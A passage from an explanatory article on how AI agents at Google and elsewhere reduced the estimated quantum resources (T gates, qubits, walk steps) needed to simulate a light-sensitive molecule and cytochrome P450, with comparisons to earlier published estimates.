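Mathematicians call this a Bernstein polynomial. Evaluating it directly would again require multiplications, but the four factors that multiply the coefficients w₀ to w₃ are also probabilities. If someone draws three random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many are smaller than x, the chances of counting 0, 1, 2 or 3 are (1−x)³, 3x(1−x)², 3x²(1−x) and x³.

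If x = 0.3, each of the three numbers has a 0.3 chance of being smaller than x. The probability that none of them is smaller is 0.7³ = 0.343. The probability is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441 for exactly one, 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 for exactly two, and 0.3³ = 0.027 for all three.

To see how 1/r comes out, take an invented interval in which r² runs from 16 to 20. Suitable coefficients are 0.2500, 0.2396, 0.2311 and 0.2236. At x = 0.3, r² is 17.2, and the average is

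0.343 × 0.2500 + 0.441 × 0.2396 + 0.189 × 0.2311 + 0.027 × 0.2236 = 0.2411.

The true value of 1/√17.2 is also 0.2411 to four decimal places.

The quantum circuit replaces the three random numbers with three registers, each in an equal superposition of all its values. It compares x with each register, counts how many registers hold a smaller value, and uses the count and the interval to look up a coefficient in a table of 512 entries. There is no sampling noise, because all the branches exist at once and the walk step encodes their average.

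Comparing two numbers takes gates in proportion to their length, whereas multiplying them takes roughly the product of their lengths. Three comparisons and a short table therefore use only 3,060 T gates, less than a sixth of the previous number. Goyal and Sigman described this way of simulating Bernstein polynomials for ordinary random numbers in 2012. In Google's search, the idea of using it here developed through another exchange between teams.

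The label registers have to give each pair of particles the right weight. An oxygen nucleus, with charge 8, attracts an electron eight times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus does at the same distance, so the oxygen-electron pair needs eight times the weight.

The earlier circuit creates these unequal weights with alias sampling. It starts with equal weights, reads a threshold and an alternative label from a lookup table, and switches to the alternative depending on a comparison with the threshold. It does this separately for the two particles in a pair. Some of the resulting pairs have the wrong weight, because a particle can't interact with itself and pairs of nuclei need a reduced weight. The circuit corrects this with one round of amplitude amplification, which strengthens the wanted part of a superposition. That round runs the preparation three times, and each run samples two labels,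 so the circuit performs alias sampling six times in total.

The new circuit relies on a simple physical fact: a nucleus of charge 8 attracts an electron exactly as eight separate unit charges at the same point would. It therefore creates branches of equal weight and assigns each nucleus as many branches as it has units of charge. For this molecule the assignment is

| Element | Nuclei | Charge of each | Branches |
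|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 23 | 6 | 138 |
| Hydrogen | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Nitrogen | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Oxygen | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 47 | | 187 |

The total equals the number of electrons because the molecule is electrically neutral. Branches 0 to 5 might belong to the first carbon, 6 to 11 to the second, and so on. A small circuit of ordinary reversible logic can apply this rule without looking up stored weights.

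Su, Berry and colleagues had proposed this for fixed nuclei, and later work extended it to moving ones. The agents applied it to every weight in the Hamiltonian, which reduced the number of T gates needed for the preparation from 22,500 to 1,256.

Together, the three changes cut the number of T gates in each walk step by a factor of 2.98. Fetching coordinates now accounts for 83 per cent of the T gates that remain. Eliminating all those used for 1/r and the weights would reduce the step's total by only another 14 per cent.

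### Where the missing walk steps went

The full saving is the product of three factors:

**2.98 (cheaper steps) × 2.68 (fewer steps) × 1.03 (fewer qubits) ≈ 8.22**

The workspace shrank from 582 qubits to 417, but the particles still take up 5,616.

The middle factor is nearly as large as the first, but Shirobokov and colleagues say very little about it. In the main text, they explain only why each step takes less computation. The number of steps fell from 8.93 million to 3.33 million because the 1-norm fell from 2.16 × 10⁵ to 8.045 × 10⁴ hartree. In the appendix, they attribute the new 1-norm to "evaluating the 1-norm at L = 44 Å together with potential shifting".

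Potential shifting means subtracting a constant from an interaction. If the energy of a pair lies between 0 and some maximum, subtracting half the maximum moves the range to between minus half and plus half. This halves the largest absolute value, and so halves the weight that the pair adds to the 1-norm. The motion stays the same, because subtracting a constant changes only an unmeasurable overall phase. But Pocrnic and colleagues had already used this trick, and their published norm includes the benefit.

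That leaves the width of the box. Pocrnic and colleagues give a formula for the norm:

**1-norm = λ_V/(4Δ) + 3π² × 4^(n−1) × λ_T/L²**

L is the width of the box, n is the number of qubits per coordinate (here 8), and Δ is the grid spacing, L/255. λ_T is the sum of the inverse masses in units of the electron's mass. It comes to about 187, since the nuclei are so heavy that they add almost nothing. λ_V adds up the products of the charges and counts every pair twice:

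- Pairs of electrons contribute 187 × 186 = 34,782.
- An electron paired with a nucleus contributes the charge of the nucleus, which comes to 2 × 187 × 187 = 69,938 in all.
- Pairs of nuclei contribute 33,910 divided by √8, or 11,989, because their interaction has the lower cap.

The sum is 116,709. In atomic units, a box of 44 ångströms is 83.15 bohr wide, so Δ is 0.326 bohr and the formula gives about 89,500 + 13,100 = 102,600 hartree.

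This is less than half the published norm. If L is 44 *bohr* instead, Δ is 0.1725 bohr and the formula gives about 169,100 + 46,900 = 216,000 hartree, which matches the published figure. The same substitution reproduces the published norms of all five reactions in the paper to three significant figures.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation of the norm treated the box width as bohr when it was in ångströms. Other settings in the paper fit ångströms. The minimum distance between nuclei, 0.49 ångströms, equals √8 grid spacings only if the box is 44 ångströms wide. A box of 44 bohr would have a much finer grid, which allows higher momenta and stronger short-range interactions, and both raise the norm.

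Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the norm of their own circuit for a box of 44 ångströms but kept the published norm for the baseline. This mismatch accounts for a factor of about 2.1 in the 2.68-fold reduction in walk steps. When both circuits use the same box, the reduction is about 1.28-fold. That remaining reduction presumably reflects an improvement in how the new circuit encodes the Hamiltonian, but they don't break it down.

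| | Baseline as used | Baseline recalculated for 44 Å | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (hartree) | 216,000 | 102,600 | 80,450 |
| Walk steps | 8.93 million | 4.24 million | 3.33 million |
| T gates per step | 90,000 | 90,000 | 30,192 |
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,198 | 6,033 |
| Spacetime cost | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 2.37 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| Saving of the new circuit | 8.22 times | about 3.9 times | |

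On this reading, the agents reduced the number of T gates in the simulation about fourfold, and the rest of the eightfold reduction comes from a corrected number in the baseline. The recalculated column is an estimate that assumes the number of T gates per step stays the same. A smaller norm would slightly relax the accuracy that each step needs, so the older circuit might need slightly fewer T gates than the column shows.

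None of this affects the Lean proof. The theorem is about the resources the new circuit needs, which are still 6,033 logical qubits and 100,444,225,133 T gates. It doesn't cover the comparison with the baseline, which comes from published estimates that nobody has formalised.

Pocrnic and colleagues had expected the norm to matter most, describing the number of T gates in each step as relatively modest and the norm as its main multiplier. They suggested lowering the norm with pseudopotentials, which replace each atom's innermost electrons with an adjusted force and would therefore reduce the number of particles and allow a coarser grid. Google's agents could not do this because their specification fixed the Hamiltonian with all 187 electrons.

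### The angles nobody has calculated

Fewer walk steps also reduce the work an ordinary computer must do before the simulation can start. The circuit rotates a control qubit before the first walk step and after every step, so a circuit with 3,326,847 steps needs 3,326,848 rotations. The ordinary computer has to calculate the angles of these rotations, which determine which polynomial of the Hamiltonian the steps build.

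The coefficients of the polynomial are easy to calculate because they are values of Bessel functions. Converting them into rotation angles is harder because each angle depends on many coefficients. The Lean proof shows that these rotations exist, but nobody has calculated them yet. They add only 76 T gates to each step.

Nobody has calculated the earlier circuit's angles either, and with about 8.9 million of them the job would take more classical computing.

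## How did simulating the core of cytochrome P450 become two and a half times cheaper?

Every walk step in the P450 circuit needs sets of 57 rotation angles, chosen from a stored list of about 300 sets. In the earlier circuit, fetching these angles took many gates and a register of 247 qubits. Google's agents removed the lookup and the register, which accounts for most of the 2.49-fold reduction.

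### What the circuit has to estimate

Compound I is the short-lived form of the enzyme that reacts with a drug molecule. Its reactive part is an iron atom bound to a single oxygen atom. The model treats an "active space" of 63 electrons in 58 orbitals exactly and the remaining electrons as a fixed background. This active space is a standard benchmark for quantum resource estimates.

The circuit starts with the electrons in an eigenstate and runs phase estimation once. It then measures a 16-qubit register, which gives a whole number y between 0 and 65,535. A fixed formula turns y into an energy:

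**estimate = E_off + s × |cos(πy/2¹⁶)|**

The designer chooses the constants E_off and s along with the circuit. If s is zero, the estimate equals E_off regardless of the measurement result, so a circuit with no gates could pass if only the ground state counted.

The specification rules this out by requiring a root-mean-square error of at most 1 mHa for every eigenstate within 0.1 hartree of the ground state. For states above this range, the estimate only has to avoid falling more than 1 mHa below the top of the range, so nobody mistakes a high state for a low one. The range is wide enough to include the gap of about 75 mHa between two of Compound I's low-lying states, one with three unpaired electrons and one with five.

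In practice, a chemist would have to start from an approximation to the ground state. If phase estimation then has a 50 per cent chance of finding the ground state, the chemist needs two runs on average and has to prepare the approximation each time. Shirobokov and colleagues leave these extra runs out of their estimate, as earlier estimates did.

### A Hamiltonian made of squares

Most terms in the Hamiltonian describe the repulsion between electrons. Each of these terms involves four orbitals, two for each electron, so 58 orbitals give more than 11 million terms. Symmetry reduces these to about 1.5 million distinct coefficients, still far too many to load in every walk step.

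Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, compressed the repulsion into a sum of squares:

**H = one-electron terms + ½ Σ (W + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₂₉n₂₉)²**

Each n is the number of electrons in one orbital (0, 1 or 2), and W and the w's are fixed weights. A square can represent repulsion because it grows faster than the number of electrons. For a single orbital, ½n² is 0.5 with one electron and 2 with two. Two electrons counted separately would contribute only 1, so the remaining 1 represents their repulsion.

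The orbitals in the squares are mixtures of the original 58. Each mixture is described by a vector, a list of 58 numbers giving the amount of each original orbital. The P450 Hamiltonian has 126 squares in nine groups of 14, and all the squares in a group use the same 29 mixed orbitals with different weights. Describing the repulsion therefore takes 9 × 29 = 261 vectors and 126 × 30 = 3,780 weights. Each vector takes 57 angles to describe, so the total is under 19,000 numbers instead of 1.5 million.

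This method is called double-factorized tensor hypercontraction, after the two older methods it combines. Double factorization gives each square its own full set of orbitals, so the circuit uses most of its table-lookup gates for rotation angles. Tensor hypercontraction uses one large set of orbitals for all the squares, so its table of weights is long. Sharing 29 orbitals among 14 squares keeps the tables of angles and weights fairly short.

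Low and colleagues also used the fact that the model always contains exactly 63 electrons. Any term multiplied by "number of electrons minus 63" is therefore zero, so they could add such terms without changing the energies. They chose terms that made the Hamiltonian easier to compress and reduced its norm.

The compression changes the energies slightly. Low and colleagues measured the effect by applying coupled cluster, a standard approximation on classical computers, to the original and compressed Hamiltonians. The correlation energy differed by 0.28 mHa between the two. Correlation energy is the part that simpler calculations miss because they treat each electron as moving in the average field of the others. For P450, they made this comparison in a state with five more electrons of one spin than of the other, because the approximation is more reliable there.

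A good result for such a state may not carry over to states with more paired electrons. In one iron-sulphur cluster, the same kind of comparison gave a difference of 0.004 mHa, but a more demanding method applied to a low-spin state gave 8.4 mHa. Low and colleagues raised this as an open question for the whole approach. Google's specification takes the compressed Hamiltonian as given, so the Lean proof bounds the error relative to that Hamiltonian, but not any error from the compression.

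Fixing the compressed Hamiltonian also prevented the agents from looking for a better one. Shirobokov and colleagues kept it fixed to separate improvements in the circuit from improvements in the classical fitting, but they acknowledge that better representations have driven much of the recent progress.

### How squares reduce the number of steps

A sum of squares can't be negative, so a Hamiltonian written as squares plus a constant can't have an energy below that constant. As a simple example, suppose an orbital has an energy of −2 for each electron and room for only one, so that n is 0 or 1. Its energy can be rewritten as

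**−2n = 2(1 − n) − 2**

The term 2(1 − n) is never negative, so the energy can't fall below −2. In this example the limit is exact, because the energy reaches −2 when the orbital is full. In a real molecule, the electrons' interactions usually prevent all the squares from being zero at once, so the ground state lies somewhat above the limit. For the P450 model, the best upper bound in Google's proof puts the ground state at most 4.73 hartree above the limit.

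That distance is small compared with the norm of the rewritten Hamiltonian, Λ, which is 97.4 hartree. The energies of interest therefore lie near the flat bottom of the cosine curve that spectral amplification uses:

**E = lower limit + Λ(1 + cos φ)**

Here φ is the angle that phase estimation measures. Apart from its sign, the slope of the curve is Λ sin φ, and the effective norm λ_eff is the slope at the highest energy the circuit covers, 4.835 hartree above the limit. There,

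cos φ = 4.835/97.4 − 1 ≈ −0.950,

so φ is about 162 degrees and sin φ is about 0.311. The slope is 97.4 × 0.311 ≈ 30.3 hartree per radian, compared with 97.4 in the middle of the curve.

To get this benefit, the circuit encodes a kind of square root of the Hamiltonian. Each walk step applies the factors that make up the squares once in their original form and once in reverse, so the circuit has to rotate the electrons into a mixed orbital twice per step. Even so, the 2025 design needed about 3.5 times fewer Toffoli gates for P450 than the best earlier one.

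### What happens in one walk step

The outer state preparation first creates a superposition over the 126 squares and the one-electron terms, with amplitudes that reflect their weights. The inner state preparation then does the same for the 29 orbitals within a square.

Next, the circuit has to act on the electrons in the chosen orbital. The qubits represent the original 58 orbitals, and the chosen orbital is a mixture of those, so no single pair of qubits represents it. The circuit therefore rotates the orbitals until the chosen one coincides with one of the originals, acts on that original's pair of qubits, and then reverses the rotation.

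Each of these rotations, known as Givens rotations, mixes two orbitals and removes one component of the vector. For example, a mixture of three orbitals might have components 0.6, 0.48 and 0.64. One rotation combines 0.48 and 0.64 into a single component of 0.8, because 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.8². A second combines 0.6 and 0.8 into 1, so two rotations are enough. In the same way, a mixture of 58 orbitals takes 57 rotations.

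Every mixed orbital has its own 57 angles, and the circuit holds a superposition of many choices of orbital. To perform a rotation, it adds the bits of the angle to a register prepared in a state that turns the addition into a change of phase. The earlier circuit read those bits from a lookup table.

### From 1,150 qubits to 481 before the search

Low and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the simulation would need 1,150 logical qubits and 51,510 walk steps, each with 9,535 Toffoli gates. At four T gates per Toffoli, the spacetime cost is 2.26 × 10¹². Shirobokov and colleagues made several changes to this estimate before using it as a baseline.

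They first recalculated the number of steps. Covering the full energy range instead of only the ground state adds 438 steps, or 0.85 per cent. However, the published estimate had compared energies from two slightly different versions of the Hamiltonian, which made the distance from the lower limit about 0.6 hartree too large. Correcting this and using a better upper bound on the ground-state energy reduced the number of steps to about 49,060.

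Most of the reduction came from using fewer qubits. The published circuit stores each of the 57 angles in 15 bits, but 13 are enough, because reversing the sign of a whole orbital doesn't change how many electrons it contains. This saves 2 × 57 = 114 qubits. The baseline includes the 16 qubits of the phase-estimation register, which the published total leaves out, so the count after this saving is 1,052.

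Storing 57 angles of 13 bits at once takes 741 qubits. The baseline loads them in three batches of 19, which takes only 247. The circuit applies the rotations and then reverses them, so it needs the batches in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and performs five lookups instead of one. This option comes from *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026), which works out a broad range of trade-offs between qubits and gates. At one extreme, its circuits need only slightly more qubits than it takes to store the electrons.

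These options, together with further reuse of idle qubits, reduced the baseline to 481 qubits but raised the number of Toffoli gates per step from 9,535 to 11,517. The proportional saving in qubits was much larger than the increase in gates, so the spacetime cost fell by about half, to 1.09 × 10¹².

### A qubit for every option

The new circuit changes how it stores the choice of orbital. A small invented example has four orbitals, A to D, and a single three-bit angle for each:

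| Orbital | Binary label | One-hot register (A, B, C, D) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 1000 | 101 |
| B | 01 | 0100 | 011 |
| C | 10 | 0010 | 110 |
| D | 11 | 0001 | 001 |

With a binary label, a lookup table has to identify the label and write the matching angle into three more qubits. Identifying the label requires checking several qubits together, which takes AND gates and therefore T gates.

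A one-hot register has one qubit per orbital, and only the qubit for the chosen orbital is 1. The first bit of the angle is 1 for A and C, so the circuit can obtain it by combining those two qubits with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

- first bit = A ⊕ C
- middle bit = B ⊕ C
- last bit = A ⊕ B ⊕ D

If the chosen orbital is C, these come to 1, 1 and 0, which is C's angle. XOR needs only controlled-NOT gates, which count as free. The circuit can also compute each bit just before using it and undo the computation afterwards, so it doesn't need a register to hold the angle.

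Building the one-hot register in this example takes one AND gate, or four T gates. The AND gate checks whether both label qubits are 1, which gives the qubit for D. XORs give the rest. For instance, the first label qubit is 1 for C and D, so XORing it with D's qubit leaves C. Once built, the register can provide any number of angles for these four orbitals, whereas a lookup table needs new T gates for every batch of angles it loads.

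The drawback is that a one-hot register needs more qubits. The P450 circuit has 319 options, made up of 261 mixed orbitals in the squares and 58 for the one-electron terms. A binary label for them takes nine qubits, while a full one-hot register takes 319, more than the 247-qubit angle register it was supposed to replace.

Caesura, Cortes and colleagues had already considered this approach in *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025). According to Shirobokov and colleagues, the paper found one-hot encoding narrowly worse than the usual lookup because of the extra qubits, and suggested mixing it with binary encoding. The agents turned that suggestion into a complete circuit that needs fewer resources.

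### Two orbitals per qubit

In the agents' version, each one-hot qubit stands for a pair of orbitals, and one extra qubit records which member of the pair the circuit selects. A register of 145 qubits covers 290 orbitals, which include all 261 from the squares and 29 of the 58 from the one-electron terms. The circuit can use the other 29 when it rotates the orbitals for the second time in the same step.

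Pairing makes it harder to obtain the angle bits, because the circuit now has to choose between two possible values. Let M₀ be the bit for the first orbital in the chosen pair and M₁ the bit for the second. Both are XORs of one-hot qubits and take no T gates. A control qubit also determines whether the rotation should happen at all. Let α be 1 if the rotation should happen and the choice is the first orbital, and β be 1 if it should happen and the choice is the second. The circuit needs the bit

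**αM₀ ⊕ βM₁**

Written this way, every bit takes two AND gates, one for each product. The agents' circuit uses an equivalent expression with only one product:

**(α ⊕ M₁)(β ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀₁**

Here M₀₁ is 1 if both orbitals in the chosen pair have the bit set, and it is again an XOR of one-hot qubits. Multiplying out the brackets gives

αβ ⊕ αM₀ ⊕ βM₁ ⊕ M₀M₁ ⊕ M₀₁.

The two orbitals can't both be chosen at once, so αβ is always 0. Only one pair is active, so M₀M₁ equals M₀₁ and the two cancel, leaving the terms the circuit needs.

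In the four-orbital example, suppose C and D form a pair and C is chosen. Then α is 1 and β is 0. The middle bit is 1 for C and 0 for D, so the expression gives (1 ⊕ 0)(0 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 0 = 1, which is C's bit.

The baseline already used one AND gate per angle bit to control the rotation. The new circuit uses the same number, plus one more per rotation to calculate β. It needs 296 T gates to build the one-hot register but avoids all five lookups. Each time the circuit rotates the orbitals and then rotates them back, the rotations and their angles now take 11,818 T gates instead of 18,844.

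The inner state preparation also mixes one-hot and binary encoding, labelling the 126 squares with a one-hot register and the 29 orbitals within each square with five binary qubits. Each lookup of the weights now takes 390 T gates, down from 1,968. The two uses of one-hot encoding account for 96 per cent of the T gates saved per walk step.

### Replacing swaps with a sign

A smaller improvement concerns electron spin. Each orbital has one qubit for a spin-up electron and one for a spin-down electron, and both spins need the same rotations. To avoid building the rotations twice, the baseline applies them only to the spin-up qubits. When the chosen term concerns spin-down electrons, it swaps the two sets of qubits before the rotations and swaps them back afterwards. This takes four rounds of 58 controlled swaps in every walk step.

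Swapping two qubits has no effect if they are both 0, both 1, or in the symmetric combination, 01 plus 10. If they are in the antisymmetric combination, 01 minus 10, the swap reverses the sign. The sign changes cancel if an even number of the 58 orbitals are in the antisymmetric combination, and leave one minus sign if the number is odd.

The agents' circuit checks whether the number is odd and flips the sign if necessary. The check takes 58 Toffoli gates, as many as one round of swaps, and measurement clears its result without any T gates. The circuit doesn't change the electrons' qubits between its two rotations of the orbitals, so one check can replace two neighbouring rounds of swaps. This halves the number of T gates for the swaps, from 928 to 464 per step.

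### Adding up the savings

| Part of a walk step | T gates before | T gates after | T gates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 | 14,052 |
| Inner state preparation | 5,888 | 2,264 | 3,624 |
| Swapping the spins | 928 | 464 | 464 |
| Outer state preparation | 1,032 | 598 | 434 |
| Decoding the labels | 264 | 440 | −176 |
| Whole step | 45,800 | 27,402 | 18,398 |

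Decoding the labels is the only part that needs more gates than before. Rotations and their angles now account for 86 per cent of the step. The specification fixes the orbitals and the precision of their angles, so reducing this part much further would probably require a different compressed Hamiltonian.

The "after" column applies to 45,440 of the 47,487 walk steps. During those steps, 11 of the 16 phase-estimation qubits are still idle, and the circuit borrows them as workspace. Later steps have fewer idle qubits to borrow, and the last 127 have none and take 37,642 T gates each. Across all steps, and including the smaller operations missing from the table, the average is about 27,600 T gates per step, compared with about 46,070 for the baseline.

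The number of qubits fell from 481 to 333. Of the 333, 116 store the electrons, 149 are shared workspace, 41 are used for the state preparations, 16 are used for phase estimation and 11 hold the reusable resource for rotations. The one-hot registers for the squares and for the orbitals fit into the same workspace because the circuit uses them at different times.

The number of walk steps fell by only 3 per cent. It depends on an upper bound for the ground-state energy, since nobody knows the exact value and the circuit has to cover the whole range above it. The agents found a better approximate wavefunction, a combination of 3,000 electron arrangements, and checked its energy with Lean. This lowered the bound by 0.31 hartree and the effective norm from 31.23 to 30.30 hartree. Low and colleagues' 2025 analysis suggests that this form of spectral amplification can't reduce the effective norm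 for the P450 model much below 21 hartree, so the number of steps could fall by at most about another 30 per cent.

The full saving is

**1.67 (cheaper steps) × 1.44 (fewer qubits) × 1.03 (fewer steps) ≈ 2.49**

For P450, Shirobokov and colleagues corrected the baseline's energies and calculated both effective norms for the same Hamiltonian. This comparison therefore avoids the mismatch in the baseline's norm that probably accounts for about half of the reported saving for the light-sensitive molecule.

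The choice of baseline still matters when judging how far the simulation has come since 2025:

| | As published in 2025 | Adjusted baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,150 | 481 | 333 |
| Walk steps | 51,510 | about 49,060 | 47,487 |
| T gates per step | 38,140 | about 46,070 | about 27,600 |
| Total T gates | 1.96 billion | 2.26 billion | 1.31 billion |
| Spacetime cost | 2.26 × 10¹² | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

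The new circuit needs about 5.2 times fewer resources than the estimate published in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, slightly less than half of that reduction comes from the adjustments made before the agents' search. Most of the total reduction is in the number of qubits, which fell 3.5-fold. The number of T gates fell only 1.5-fold, so a machine that produces magic states at a fixed rate would still take about two thirds as long to run the new circuit as the 2025 one.

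## How do these savings compare with earlier ones, by people and by other AI systems?

The estimated quantum computing resources needed to simulate molecules like P450 had been falling for years before any AI agent worked on the problem. Much of the earlier work was on the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms inside nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues estimated the resources needed to simulate FeMoco in *Elucidating reaction mechanisms on quantum computers* (2017), and FeMoco became the field's usual test case.

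### From 10¹⁴ gates to 10⁹

The table uses one 54-orbital model of FeMoco up to 2021, and the 58-orbital model of P450 after that. It counts each Toffoli gate as four T gates.

| Year | Molecule | Estimate | Logical qubits | Walk steps | Toffolis per step | Total T gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FeMoco | Reiher and colleagues | 111 | none | none | about 10¹⁴ |
| 2019 | FeMoco | Berry and colleagues | 2,190 | 3.35 million | 26,347 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
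| 2021 | FeMoco | von Burg and colleagues | 3,725 | 463,000 | 21,753 | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2021 | FeMoco | Lee and colleagues | 2,142 | 481,000 | 10,912 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2025 | P450 | Low and colleagues | 1,150 | 51,510 | 9,535 | 1.96 × 10⁹ |
| 2026 | P450 | Google's adjusted baseline | 481 | 49,060 | 11,517 | 2.26 × 10⁹ |
| 2026 | P450 | Google's agents | 333 | 47,487 | about 6,900 | 1.31 × 10⁹ |

The 2017 circuit needs the fewest qubits. It applies the Hamiltonian's terms one after another in very short time slices, which takes little workspace but an enormous number of slices. Berry, Gidney and colleagues (2019) used walk steps instead, which cut the number of T gates several hundredfold but raised the number of qubits about twentyfold.

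Von Burg, Low and colleagues (2021) then rewrote the electron repulsion with double factorization. The new form has a much smaller 1-norm, so the number of steps fell sevenfold. In the same year Lee, Berry and colleagues introduced tensor hypercontraction in *Even More Efficient Quantum Computations of Chemistry Through Tensor Hypercontraction*. It left the number of steps almost unchanged but halved the gates in each step and needed 42 per cent fewer qubits. Between 2017 and 2021 the number of T gates fell nearly 5,000-fold, but the product of qubits and T gates fell only about 250-fold because the later circuits use many more qubits.

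Goings, White and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to P450 and chose the 58-orbital active space that later estimates also use. Caesura, Cortes and colleagues (2025) reduced the 1-norm further and reported a runtime up to 234 times shorter than with earlier methods. That figure doesn't belong in the table because it measures runtime on a particular kind of photonic machine and includes gains from the machine's layout.

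FeMoco and P450 are different molecules, so the drop in the table between 2021 and 2025 is only a rough guide to progress. The choice of model also affects the count. Lee and colleagues' method needs six times as many Toffolis for a larger, 76-orbital model of FeMoco as for the smaller one. All the rows allow an error of about 1 mHa, but the older estimates apply that limit to phase estimation, while Google's specification applies it to every approximation in the circuit. Reiher and colleagues' figure for an error of 0.1 mHa is about ten times their figure for 1 mHa.

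People made most of their recent progress by finding ways to write the Hamiltonian that need fewer steps. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of steps fell ninefold, while the number of Toffolis per step fell only from about 10,900 to about 9,500.

### What the agents were allowed to change

Google's P450 specification closed off exactly that route by fixing the compressed Hamiltonian. The agents could work on the other factors, with these results:

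| Kind of improvement | Earlier example | P450 | C₂₃H₂₀N₃O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better representation of the Hamiltonian | Double factorization | Ruled out | Particles and grid fixed |
| Fewer walk steps | Spectral amplification | 1.03 times | About 1.28 times, with equal boxes |
| Cheaper steps | Tensor hypercontraction | 1.67 times | 2.98 times |
| Fewer qubits | Loading angles in batches | 1.44 times | 1.03 times |
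| Layout on a physical machine | Photonic layout for P450 | Not counted | Not counted |

The rows overlap somewhat. Spectral amplification, for instance, only works because someone first wrote the Hamiltonian as a sum of squares.

The agents' improvement for P450, a factor of 2.49, is about as large as the improvement usually reported in a good paper in this field. Lee and colleagues improved on double factorization by a factor of about 3.3 in qubits times T gates, and the 2025 P450 design needed about 3.5 times fewer Toffolis than its best predecessor. The compilation improvements in Google's baseline, all made by people, roughly halved the required resources again within about a year. The agents' result is in line with this trend, but it is more impressive than the number alone suggests because it came from the part of the problem that had improved least since 2021.

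The saving for the light-sensitive molecule looks similar when both circuits use the same box, at a factor of about 3.9. Pocrnic and colleagues published the first version of that circuit in 2026, so other researchers had only had months to look for waste in it, whereas P450 had been a benchmark for four years.

### Other AI systems that search for circuits

Other AI agents had done this kind of work before Google's. In March 2026 a group of researchers estimated the quantum computing resources needed to break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects some cryptocurrencies. They withheld their circuits for security reasons but released the program that tested them, which a public contest called ecdsa.fail soon adopted. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people entered,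 most of them with no background in quantum computing, and that their AI coding agents cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

Three papers in October 2026 extended the approach.

| Work | Tasks | Result | How it checks circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Eight, from chemistry to number theory | Fewer Toffolis and fewer qubits in seven | Simulation, on samples where there are too many inputs |
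| Khattar and colleagues | Fusion, error-correcting codes, chemistry | Improvements found but not yet released | Random tests with a statistical bound |
| Crichigno and Flammia | Encoding electrons, moving qubits, building small circuits | 37, 73 and up to 66 per cent lower cost | Exact checks |

Gu and colleagues, at Harvard and Anthropic, had a language model propose circuits as Python programs, while a separate evaluator checked and scored them. Anthropic reports that some of the gains were tenfold or more. According to the news report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, the model was Claude Mythos 5 and the score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits, which is close to Google's measure. One search ran for about 53 hours, and people only described the task and occasionally asked for a wider range of ideas.

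The eighth task was modular inversion, which means finding a reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around. With a modulus of 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. A known classical method called divsteps involves a long series of choices, and a reversible circuit would normally have to record each one to undo it later. The model's circuit recomputes some of the earlier choices from the numbers still in its registers, and records only those that would take many gates to recompute. This changes the algorithm itself, as Google's agents did in P450 when they dropped the angle lookup.

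In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) used agents on a different layer. One task was to choose how to represent electrons on qubits. A poor choice makes each term of the Hamiltonian act on many qubits. For a lattice of 225 sites, the agents reduced the number of qubits acted on, summed over all terms, from 17,025 to 10,749. In another task, they cut the number of swaps needed to bring data together on a 64-qubit grid by 73 per cent. In the last, they removed up to 66 per cent of the controlled-NOT gates from circuits of up to eight qubits.

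These percentages aren't comparable with Google's, because Google's measure leaves out Clifford gates, which include swaps and controlled-NOT gates. A 73 per cent cut in swaps would therefore save nothing by that measure, though it could determine whether a program runs on a machine without error correction.

A more recent system works on the error-correction layer. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) have a language model write programs that generate Clifford circuits for tasks such as preparing logical qubits. Their verifier exhaustively checks whether the circuits are fault-tolerant.

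### Why testing isn't enough for the chemistry circuits

Khattar and colleagues' statistical method applies to "kickmix" circuits, which consist of reversible classical logic, changes of phase, and measurements that clear workspace. Such a circuit turns each definite pattern of 0s and 1s into one other pattern, so an ordinary computer can simulate it one input at a time, even with hundreds of millions of gates. The computer can try every possible input if there are few, and otherwise tries a random sample.

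Suppose a circuit passes N random tests without a failure. Khattar and colleagues then bound its true failure rate by

**failure rate < 88.7 / N**

with a chance of less than 1 in 2¹²⁸ that a worse circuit would slip through. For 102,400 tests, the limit is just under 0.1 per cent. A circuit with failure rate f can push the quantum state away from the correct one by at most 2√f, which here is about 0.06.

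That may be good enough for a subroutine that runs once. But the simulation of the light-sensitive molecule repeats its step 3.33 million times, and the total error must stay below 0.01. If the errors add up, each step can be off by at most 3 × 10⁻⁹. To guarantee this by random testing, the circuit would have to pass about 4 × 10¹⁹ tests in a row, and even an ordinary 95 per cent confidence level would require more than 10¹⁸. This calculation is pessimistic, since real errors often partly cancel. A circuit that works on every input has no error of this kind, which a proof can establish but random testing can't.

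Another obstacle is that a complete walk step creates superpositions, which kickmix circuits can't create. For their chemistry benchmark, Khattar and colleagues test the lookup tables and rotations, and use formulas to estimate the resources needed for the untested parts.

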